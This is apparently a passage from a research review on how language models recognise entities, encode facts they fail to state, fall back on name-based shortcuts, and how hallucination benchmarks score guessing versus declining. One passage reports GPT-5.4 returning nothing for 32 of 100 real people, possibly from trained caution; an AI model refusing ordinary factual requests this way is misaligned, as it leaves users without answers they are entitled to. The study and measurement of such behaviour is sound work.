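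Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When the model is asked a question, features associated with being unable to answer are active by default, and features for known entities suppress them. When asked which sport "Michael Batkin" plays, the model said it couldn't find a record of such a person. When the researchers boosted the known-entity features, it named a seemingly random sport instead. When they weakened those features in a question about Michael Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball".

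The mechanism can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a famous one he didn't write. Some known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed them, the model eventually declined to answer. So a model can have an internal signal that separates familiar names from unfamiliar ones and still answer wrongly because it recognises a name.

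Models may also have other signals for particular facts. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in an older Gemma model whose activation differed before right and wrong answers. It distinguished the two with a score of 0.73, where guessing would score 0.5. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (2025) also describes internal differences that predict whether a model is about to recall a specific fact correctly.

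### Steering a feature and using it

In steering experiments, a large artificial change to a feature can alter the model's answer, but the feature may never reach that value in ordinary use. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore repeated the test on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with both ordinary and extreme values.

The original steering result held up. On 400 questions about unknown entities, strong steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. This steering covered every token from the entity's name to the end of the question. When Che and Li changed the unknown-entity feature only at the last token of the name, setting it to an extreme value raised the share by 12 percentage points. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised the share by 1.5 points, which could easily be chance.

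They also paired questions about known and unknown entities and swapped the feature's natural values between them. If the feature explains why the model declines more often for unknown entities, copying its value from an unknown entity into a question about a known one should make the model decline, and copying in the other direction should make it answer. They expressed each effect as a share of the natural difference in how often the model declined, which was 27.7 percentage points for Gemma (148 pairs) and 44.75 for Llama (400 pairs). The table also shows results for a *known–unknown direction*, which is the difference between the average internal states for the two groups and doesn't depend on a sparse autoencoder.

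| What they swapped | Copying the unknown entity's value into the known question | Copying the known entity's value into the unknown question |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 7% |
| Known-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 5% | 20% |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 27% | 61% |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 89% | 7% |

None of the four results for the published features is statistically distinguishable from zero. With only 148 pairs, a modest effect is still possible, but the features don't account for most of the difference.

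In Llama, inserting the signal for an unknown entity reproduces most of the natural difference, while removing it has little effect. Both could be true if the model has several copies of the same information. Adding one false signal may be enough to make the model decline to answer, but when researchers remove one true signal, the others still work. Che and Li changed only one token in one layer, so the small effect of removal doesn't prove that the model ignores the information.

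Another of their experiments helps explain why models give different answers when an entity goes by different names. Gemma 2 2B answered questions correctly 11.2 percentage points more often when the question used an entity's common name, such as "Battlefield Play4Free", than when it used a rare one, such as "BFP4F". Copying the whole internal state from the last token of the common name into the question with the rare name raised accuracy by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature made no difference (−0.2 points). The state at the end of the name therefore contains nearly everything that made the common name easier, but the known-entity feature doesn't explain the improvement.

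*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) found a direction in the internal states of four models with 1 to 9 billion parameters that separated fake entities from real ones perfectly, but steering along it barely changed whether the models declined to answer. The direction that did control declining was weak at detecting fake entities. The perfect separation might partly reflect how the fake names look, a concern that also applies to the invented names in PRISM. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) found that steering the Polish model Bielik could suppress declining as easily as induce it.

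These 2026 studies use small models, and the models Che and Li used are from 2024 or earlier. The studies show that the earlier steering results can be reproduced and need a narrower interpretation, but they don't show how the largest current models recognise entities.

### Facts that a model encodes but doesn't state

A model may contain information about the right answer and still give a wrong one. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

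For each question, they had the model produce 1,000 answers, and added the right one if it was missing. They then scored every distinct answer in several ways. "External" scores use only the model's output, such as the probability of producing an answer or of calling it true when asked. The "internal" score comes from a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's internal states. Knowledge of a fact, on their definition, is the share of pairs in which the right answer outranks the wrong one:

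*K* = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one right and one wrong answer

One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. Pairing each of the two acceptable answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. The model's probabilities ranked three pairs correctly (*K* = 0.375), while the probe ranked all eight correctly (*K* = 1).

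On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

These results are good evidence that a model's answers can understate the information inside it, but that information isn't necessarily a stored fact. For example, the name "Volvo B58" includes the manufacturer, so a probe could rank "Volvo" highly because the word appears in the question. Gekhman and colleagues chose questions about manufacturers because they considered them hard to guess, but LAMA-UHN had excluded most such questions because they contained the answer. This cue is much less likely to help with questions about spouses or authors, where the probe also outperformed the external scores.

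A probe can also rank the right answer first by luck. With nine wrong answers, a random ranking would do this a tenth of the time. Luck should matter less here, because 1,000 attempts at a hard question will usually produce many different wrong answers. Still, the hidden information was difficult to use in practice. Taking each model's most likely word at every step gave 21.2% correct answers on average. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised this to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

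The weights of newer models are often private, so researchers have to look for the same gap in the models' answers. Calderon and colleagues tested whether models could supply a fact when given the passage it came from. By this measure, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of facts from unpopular ones. It could directly recall 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored unpopular ones. The researchers conclude that rare facts are mostly stored but hard to retrieve.

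The stricter standard for recall could produce much of this contrast by itself, since a model must pass all four tests to count as recalling a fact but only one of two to count as having stored it. If a model independently passed each test 90% of the time for popular facts and 80% for rare ones, it would seem to have stored 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, a gap of 3 points, but to recall 66% and 41%, a gap of 25.

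A comparison that avoids this problem also supports their explanation. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the direction of the original text, and 74% when it reversed it. In multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the models. They could apparently recognise a connection they had trouble producing, although the options may also have made some wrong answers easy to eliminate.

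### From finding a fact to showing its use

Suppose a probe can read "Sweden" from a model's internal state after the model processes the name Astrid Lindgren. The model may have stored her birthplace, or the state may only reflect that the name is Swedish, which is the same cue a model would use as a shortcut. Running the probe on invented Swedish names would help distinguish the two. If it reads "Sweden" from those as well, its success with Lindgren is not evidence of a stored fact.

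A model may represent a fact internally without using it to answer. The models' answers alone suggested this in the comparisons of rivers and cities, where models often picked an entity that ranked lower by their own numbers. To show that a model used a fact, researchers have to change the internal state that represents it, keep that state within its normal range, alter as little else as possible, and check that the answer changes. If the answer stays the same, the model may still have used the fact, because it may have another copy elsewhere.

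A single answer can also have more than one source. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly answered "Austin". They found features for Texas among its intermediate steps, similar to the internal traces of intermediate answers found with SOCRATES. When they replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", so the intermediate step did influence the answer. But they also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, and both routes contributed to the answer. Their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, so we can't yet use it to estimate how often models combine routes like this.

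## How far to trust an answer when models use shortcuts

Most people who ask a model a question can't inspect its internal states and have only the answer and perhaps a benchmark score. One argument for distrusting both is that a model's accuracy depends partly on surface cues, which fail in some settings, so accuracy measured in one setting doesn't carry over to another.

Good evidence supports the first premise for older and smaller models. BERT-base lost almost a third of its LAMA score when Poerner and colleagues removed the helpful names, and the order of the names affected the answers of all ten open models that compared rivers and cities. For current models, the evidence is thinner and more mixed. When a text didn't mention a famous person's occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes supplied it from memory, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never did. The second premise is hard to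 deny, because how often a cue leads to the right answer depends on the questions as well as the cue.

The conclusion holds only to a degree. If a model knows a share *k* of the answers and follows a cue on the rest, and the cue goes from being right on a share *v*₁ of the questions to a share *v*₂, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − *k*)(*v*₂ − *v*₁)

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of questions (*k* = 0.6) and takes a shortcut on the rest. If the share of shortcut answers that are correct (*v*) falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the model's overall accuracy falls from 92% to 72%. With *k* = 0.95, the same fall in *v* lowers accuracy only from 99% to 96.5%. A model that takes a shortcut whenever it lacks a fact can therefore be accurate almost everywhere if it seldom lacks one. When a model fails a test for shortcuts, we learn that it uses one, but usually not how often it does so on ordinary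 questions.

Cue-conflict questions may also be rare in ordinary use. If they make up 2% of someone's questions and the model knows the answer to 60% of them, shortcuts cause errors on 0.8% of all that person's questions. An error rate that low is acceptable for a few casual questions, but it doesn't help anyone interested in the exceptions. Suppose a historian uses the model to find the birthplaces of 1,000 people with Swedish names, 50 of whom were born outside Sweden. The model gets 98% of the birthplaces right but finds only 30 of the 50 exceptions, so the historian concludes that 3% were born abroad when the true figure is 5%. A larger sample wouldn't fix this, because the errors all lower the estimate.

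### The chance that an answer is right

Suppose a user sees an answer that agrees with the cue, such as "Sweden" for someone called Lindgren. When the cue is right, the model gives this answer whether or not it knows the fact. When the cue is wrong, the model gives it only if it doesn't know the fact, which happens on a share (1 − *k*)(1 − *v*) of all questions. If knowledge is always right and independent of the cue, the chance that the answer is right is:

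P(right, given that it agrees with the cue) = *v* / (*v* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *v*))

| | *v* = 0.8 | *v* = 0.5 | *v* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0.6 | 91% | 71% | 52% |
| *k* = 0.2 | 83% | 56% | 35% |

Under these assumptions, an answer that goes against the cue is always right, because only knowledge could have produced it. Real models also store errors and follow other cues, so in practice such an answer can be wrong. Still, for someone named Lindgren, the answer "Minnesota" is probably safer to trust than "Sweden", which the name suggests.

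The independence assumption matters less here than it did for overall accuracy. When the cue is right, the model gives the same answer whether it uses knowledge or the cue, so only its knowledge of the exceptions affects the result. If the model knows 60% of the answers overall but only 30% of the exceptions, the 91% in the table falls to 85%.

For questions about obscure entities, *k* will usually be lower, and *v* may be lower too, depending on the cue. A village's name can suggest its country just as well when the village is obscure. Fame is probably a worse guide to size when neither entity is famous. Co-occurrence can be worse still, as GPT-J's errors on rarely mentioned facts suggest.

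Almost by definition, *v* is lower for people who ask about exceptions, and they may be a large share of those who ask. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 people with Swedish names were born in Sweden. If users ask about all 200 exceptions, perhaps because something they read made them wonder, but about only 200 of the other 800, then the cue is right for half of the people they ask about. With *k* = 0.6, the chance that the same model's answer of "Sweden" is right falls from 91% to 71%.

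Users rarely know *k* or *v*, but they can ask whether someone who knew only the name would have given the same answer. If so, the answer adds little information beyond the cue, unless the model very probably knows the fact.

### Four failures that need different remedies

| Failure | Example | What can help | What probably won't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | It infers an unknown actor's native language from the surname | A source, or permission to say "I don't know" | More reasoning |
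| It has the facts but doesn't use them | It picks the shorter river, though it can state both lengths | Writing down both lengths first | More training on river lengths |
| It can reach the fact only under another name | It knows David Guetta's occupation but not Jack Back's | Putting the usual name in the question | Asking again under the same name |
| The answer is true but the text doesn't support it | It labels Sheryl Crow an entertainer because of her name, when the text mentions only her hobbies | Hiding the name, or asking for the supporting sentence | Checking the label in an encyclopedia |

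If a model knows the relevant facts, having it write them down before answering is often enough, as the gains from chain of thought in the river and city comparisons showed. If it lacks a fact, asking it to reason can waste effort and do harm, because it may argue from another cue instead. Qwen3-32B, for example, reasoned that a river known for its waterfalls was probably long.

Whether an unsupported but true answer is a failure depends on the task. Someone who wants to know what Sheryl Crow does for a living gets the right answer, but a researcher counting how many short biographies mention an occupation will get the wrong total.

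### Whether confidence helps

A model that gives a different answer each time probably hasn't firmly stored the fact. Consistent answers are much weaker evidence that it has, because a model that relies on the name Lindgren can answer "Sweden" every time. GPT-2 XL was confident about the citizenship of people who don't exist. Detectors that read a model's internal states were also poor at catching errors caused by associations with the subject.

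Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence*, tested whether models keep their consistent answers under pressure. In a pilot, they took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. They then showed it made-up replies attributed to other AI systems, all giving the same wrong answer. Its accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

They proposed looking at what else the model knows about the answer. They collected 2,000 questions, 500 each from natural science, arts and culture, social science and sport, and added an average of about eight related questions to each. Some were yes-or-no questions about an attribute of the right answer or something that follows from it, and others were multiple-choice questions that separate it from similar entities. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote them, other models screened them, and at least two of three human experts had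 to approve each one. The *neighbour-consistency* score of a fact is:

*S* = *p*₀ × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p*₀ is how often the model answers the main question correctly in 30 attempts, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the same for the *m* related questions, with 10 attempts each.

The researchers then kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly every time, so these questions didn't differ in ordinary consistency. They compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest, and each group had 161 to 250 questions. The table shows how far accuracy fell from almost 100% when the model saw misleading statements from other AI systems.

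| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 18.7% | 28.3% |

The gap appears in all four models, so the score predicts how easily a model switches away from a right answer. But the falls are much smaller than in the pilot. In the main experiment, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct still got 62% of the low-scoring facts right even when all the other systems agreed on a wrong answer. The size of the fall evidently depends a lot on the questions and the set-up. Asking a model to reconsider its first answer usually helped, and reduced the fall for Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct's low-scoring facts from 28.8% to 16.0%. A chain of thought sometimes made the results worse.

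One of the study's examples looks very much like a shortcut. The question describes the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad, which ran "from Belfast to Burnham Junction", and asks which city in Waldo County, Maine, the line started in. The model answered "Belfast" every time, but it answered no when asked separately whether Belfast is in Waldo County. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a gap in the model's knowledge of geography, but a simpler explanation for the correct answer is that the model took it from the question.

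But a low score doesn't always mean a shortcut. DeepSeek-V3 rated the low-scoring facts as more difficult and less popular, with a median popularity of about 4 out of 10 compared with 7 for the high-scoring ones. A model could have memorised an obscure fact and know little else about the subject. The formula also gives a score of zero if a model never gets one of eight related questions right, even if it always gets the other seven right. If it got the eighth right once in ten attempts, the second factor would be 0.75. One related question asks whether "Emma", meaning Queen Emma, is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii. A model could easily say no because it doesn't know which Emma the question means.

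Users can't calculate this score for an answer they are unsure of, because the related questions are built around the right answer. They could build the questions around the model's answer instead, but a model can also be consistent about a wrong answer.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to keep its answers about 100 newly learned facts unchanged when related or unrelated text came first. With such text present, the model got 60.6% right, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods, though those methods used a third as many training examples. This training could make closed-book answers more dependable. It could also make the fourth kind of failure worse, because the model may keep to its stored facts when a user wants it to follow the text.

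### How often models guess instead of declining

A model that lacks a fact can decline to answer, and leading models differ greatly in how often they do. The testing firm behind Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions from fields such as law, health and business, calculates what it calls a hallucination rate:

rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

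In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model failed to answer correctly, not of the whole test. The rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. On the benchmark's leaderboard, it was 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

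A low rate doesn't show that a model knows much. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. High accuracy also doesn't show that a model declines when it should. Claude Fable 5.1, since superseded, had the highest accuracy on the later leaderboard, at 68%, and a net score of 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, the model was wrong on 22% of the questions and declined or gave a partial answer on only 10%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and rate of 11% imply that it was right on about 59% and wrong on about 5%. Claude Fable 5.1 gave more right answers, but about 24% of its definite answers were wrong, compared with 7% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

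The rate also leaves out correct guesses. Suppose a model lacks the answer to 40 questions, guesses on 20 and declines the other 20. If half of its guesses are right, those 10 count towards its accuracy, and its rate is 10 wrong answers out of the remaining 30 questions, or 33%. If a good cue makes 80% of its guesses right, the rate falls to 4 out of 24, or 17%, although the model guesses just as often. A model could have a low rate because the benchmark contains helpful cues, and guess wrongly much more often on questions without them.

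Invented entities avoid this problem, since there is nothing for the model to know. Giordano and Razniewski asked three models for facts about 100 entities that don't exist, such as the Valdora Strait, and told them to return an empty list if they didn't know the subject. GPT-5.4 described 22 of the entities, DeepSeek V3.2 described 43 and Llama 4 Scout described 91. Some of the statements may have been fairly harmless guesses from the name, such as that the Valdora Strait is a strait, but GPT-5.4 averaged almost ten statements for each entity it described, and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 45.

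GPT-5.4 also returned nothing for 32 of 100 real people in another part of the study, possibly because its developer trained it to be careful about people. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. How often a model answers can also depend on its settings. Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 real entities at low reasoning effort, but for only 15 at high effort. At high effort it stated 30.6% of the reference facts, up from 17.2%, but the reference texts supported only 54.2% of its statements, down from 70.8%.

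### Checks that a user can make

A user can check a model's answer to a comparison by asking for the underlying facts in separate conversations. If the model's choice of the longer river conflicts with the lengths it gives, the user knows to look up the lengths. Agreement is less informative, because a model that assumes a famous river is long may also guess a large number for its length. The check is harder to apply to a single fact such as a birthplace. A user could ask where the person went to school, but a model that guesses a Swedish birthplace from a Swedish name may guess a Swedish school too.

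Asking the question again with the options reversed catches a model that picks whichever name comes first. A model that guesses at random will still choose the same entity both times in half the cases, and one that always chooses the more famous entity will pass every time. If the answer changes, the user learns that the model has no firm basis for it, but not which answer is right.

Asking about the same entity under an alias can remove a cue that the usual name contains. In the case above where *k* = 0.6 and *v* = 0.5, an answer that agrees with the cue has a 71% chance of being right. Suppose the model can retrieve a known fact under the alias 80% of the time, and that a guess under the alias matches the first answer 20% of the time (both figures are invented). The chance that the first answer was right then rises to 88% if the model repeats it and falls to 57% if the model changes it.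 A changed answer is a good reason to look the fact up, but it doesn't show that the first answer was wrong. The alias can also contain a cue of its own, as "Mirror Kisses" does for a singer, and many entities have no alias that the model is likely to know.

Masking names is useful when the answer should come from a text. In Wang and Song's test, it removed all of GPT-5.6 Luna's remembered labels. If masking changes a label, the user should check whether the text supports it. The text may support a label that stays the same, but other details may also have identified the person, or the model may have misread the text the same way twice. Masking can also remove information that the answer needs, and it makes no sense for a closed-book question about the named entity.

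All of these checks compare the model's answers with each other, so a false fact that the model has stored firmly can pass every one. Supplying a source adds new information and is the only one of the five that can help when the model lacks the fact. But the source can be wrong or irrelevant. When Xu and colleagues gave the four models misleading passages, accuracy fell by 12–15% for high-scoring facts and 19–24% for low-scoring ones. One model correctly named "Sexy Boy" as the song by the duo AIR on a film soundtrack, then switched to "Kelly Watch the Stars" after reading the true but irrelevant statement that this second song had not won a Grammy. A model can also ignore a good source and answer from memory, so the user still has to find the sentence in the source that supports the answer.

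### What a benchmark should report

Benchmarks could make their scores easier to apply elsewhere by giving separate accuracies for questions where a particular cue is right and questions where it is wrong. Users could then estimate the accuracy for their own mix of questions:

expected accuracy = *v* × accuracy when the cue is right + (1 − *v*) × accuracy when it is wrong

A model with *k* = 0.6 scores 100% on questions where the cue gives the right answer and 60% on the rest. If the cue is right for only 30% of a user's questions (*v* = 0.3), the user should expect 72% accuracy, even if the benchmark's average is 92%. This estimate assumes that the user's questions are otherwise about as hard as the benchmark's, so the results should also include a breakdown by entity popularity. The score of a simple program that follows only the cue would show how much of the test a model could pass without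 any knowledge.

Benchmarks should report wrong answers and refusals separately. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a score with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models and their developers to attempt every question. The size of the penalty can change which model scores higher. With no penalty, Claude Fable 5.1 leads Gemini 4 Carbon by about 9 points, but when each wrong answer cancels out a right one, it trails by 8. The right penalty depends on how much an error would harm the user, so no single score will suit everyone.

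A benchmark could also ask each question twice, with the options in both orders or with the entity under two different names, and report how often the model is right both times. This score needs its own baseline, because a model that guesses independently between two options will be right both times in a quarter of cases. Probe questions would show how many errors involve facts the model can state. When a model works from a text, labels that are true but that the text doesn't support should count as a separate kind of error.

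Finally, reports of a score should include the model's version, its effort setting, and the version of the questions. When Artificial Analysis updated its benchmark to remove questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell, although the models hadn't changed.
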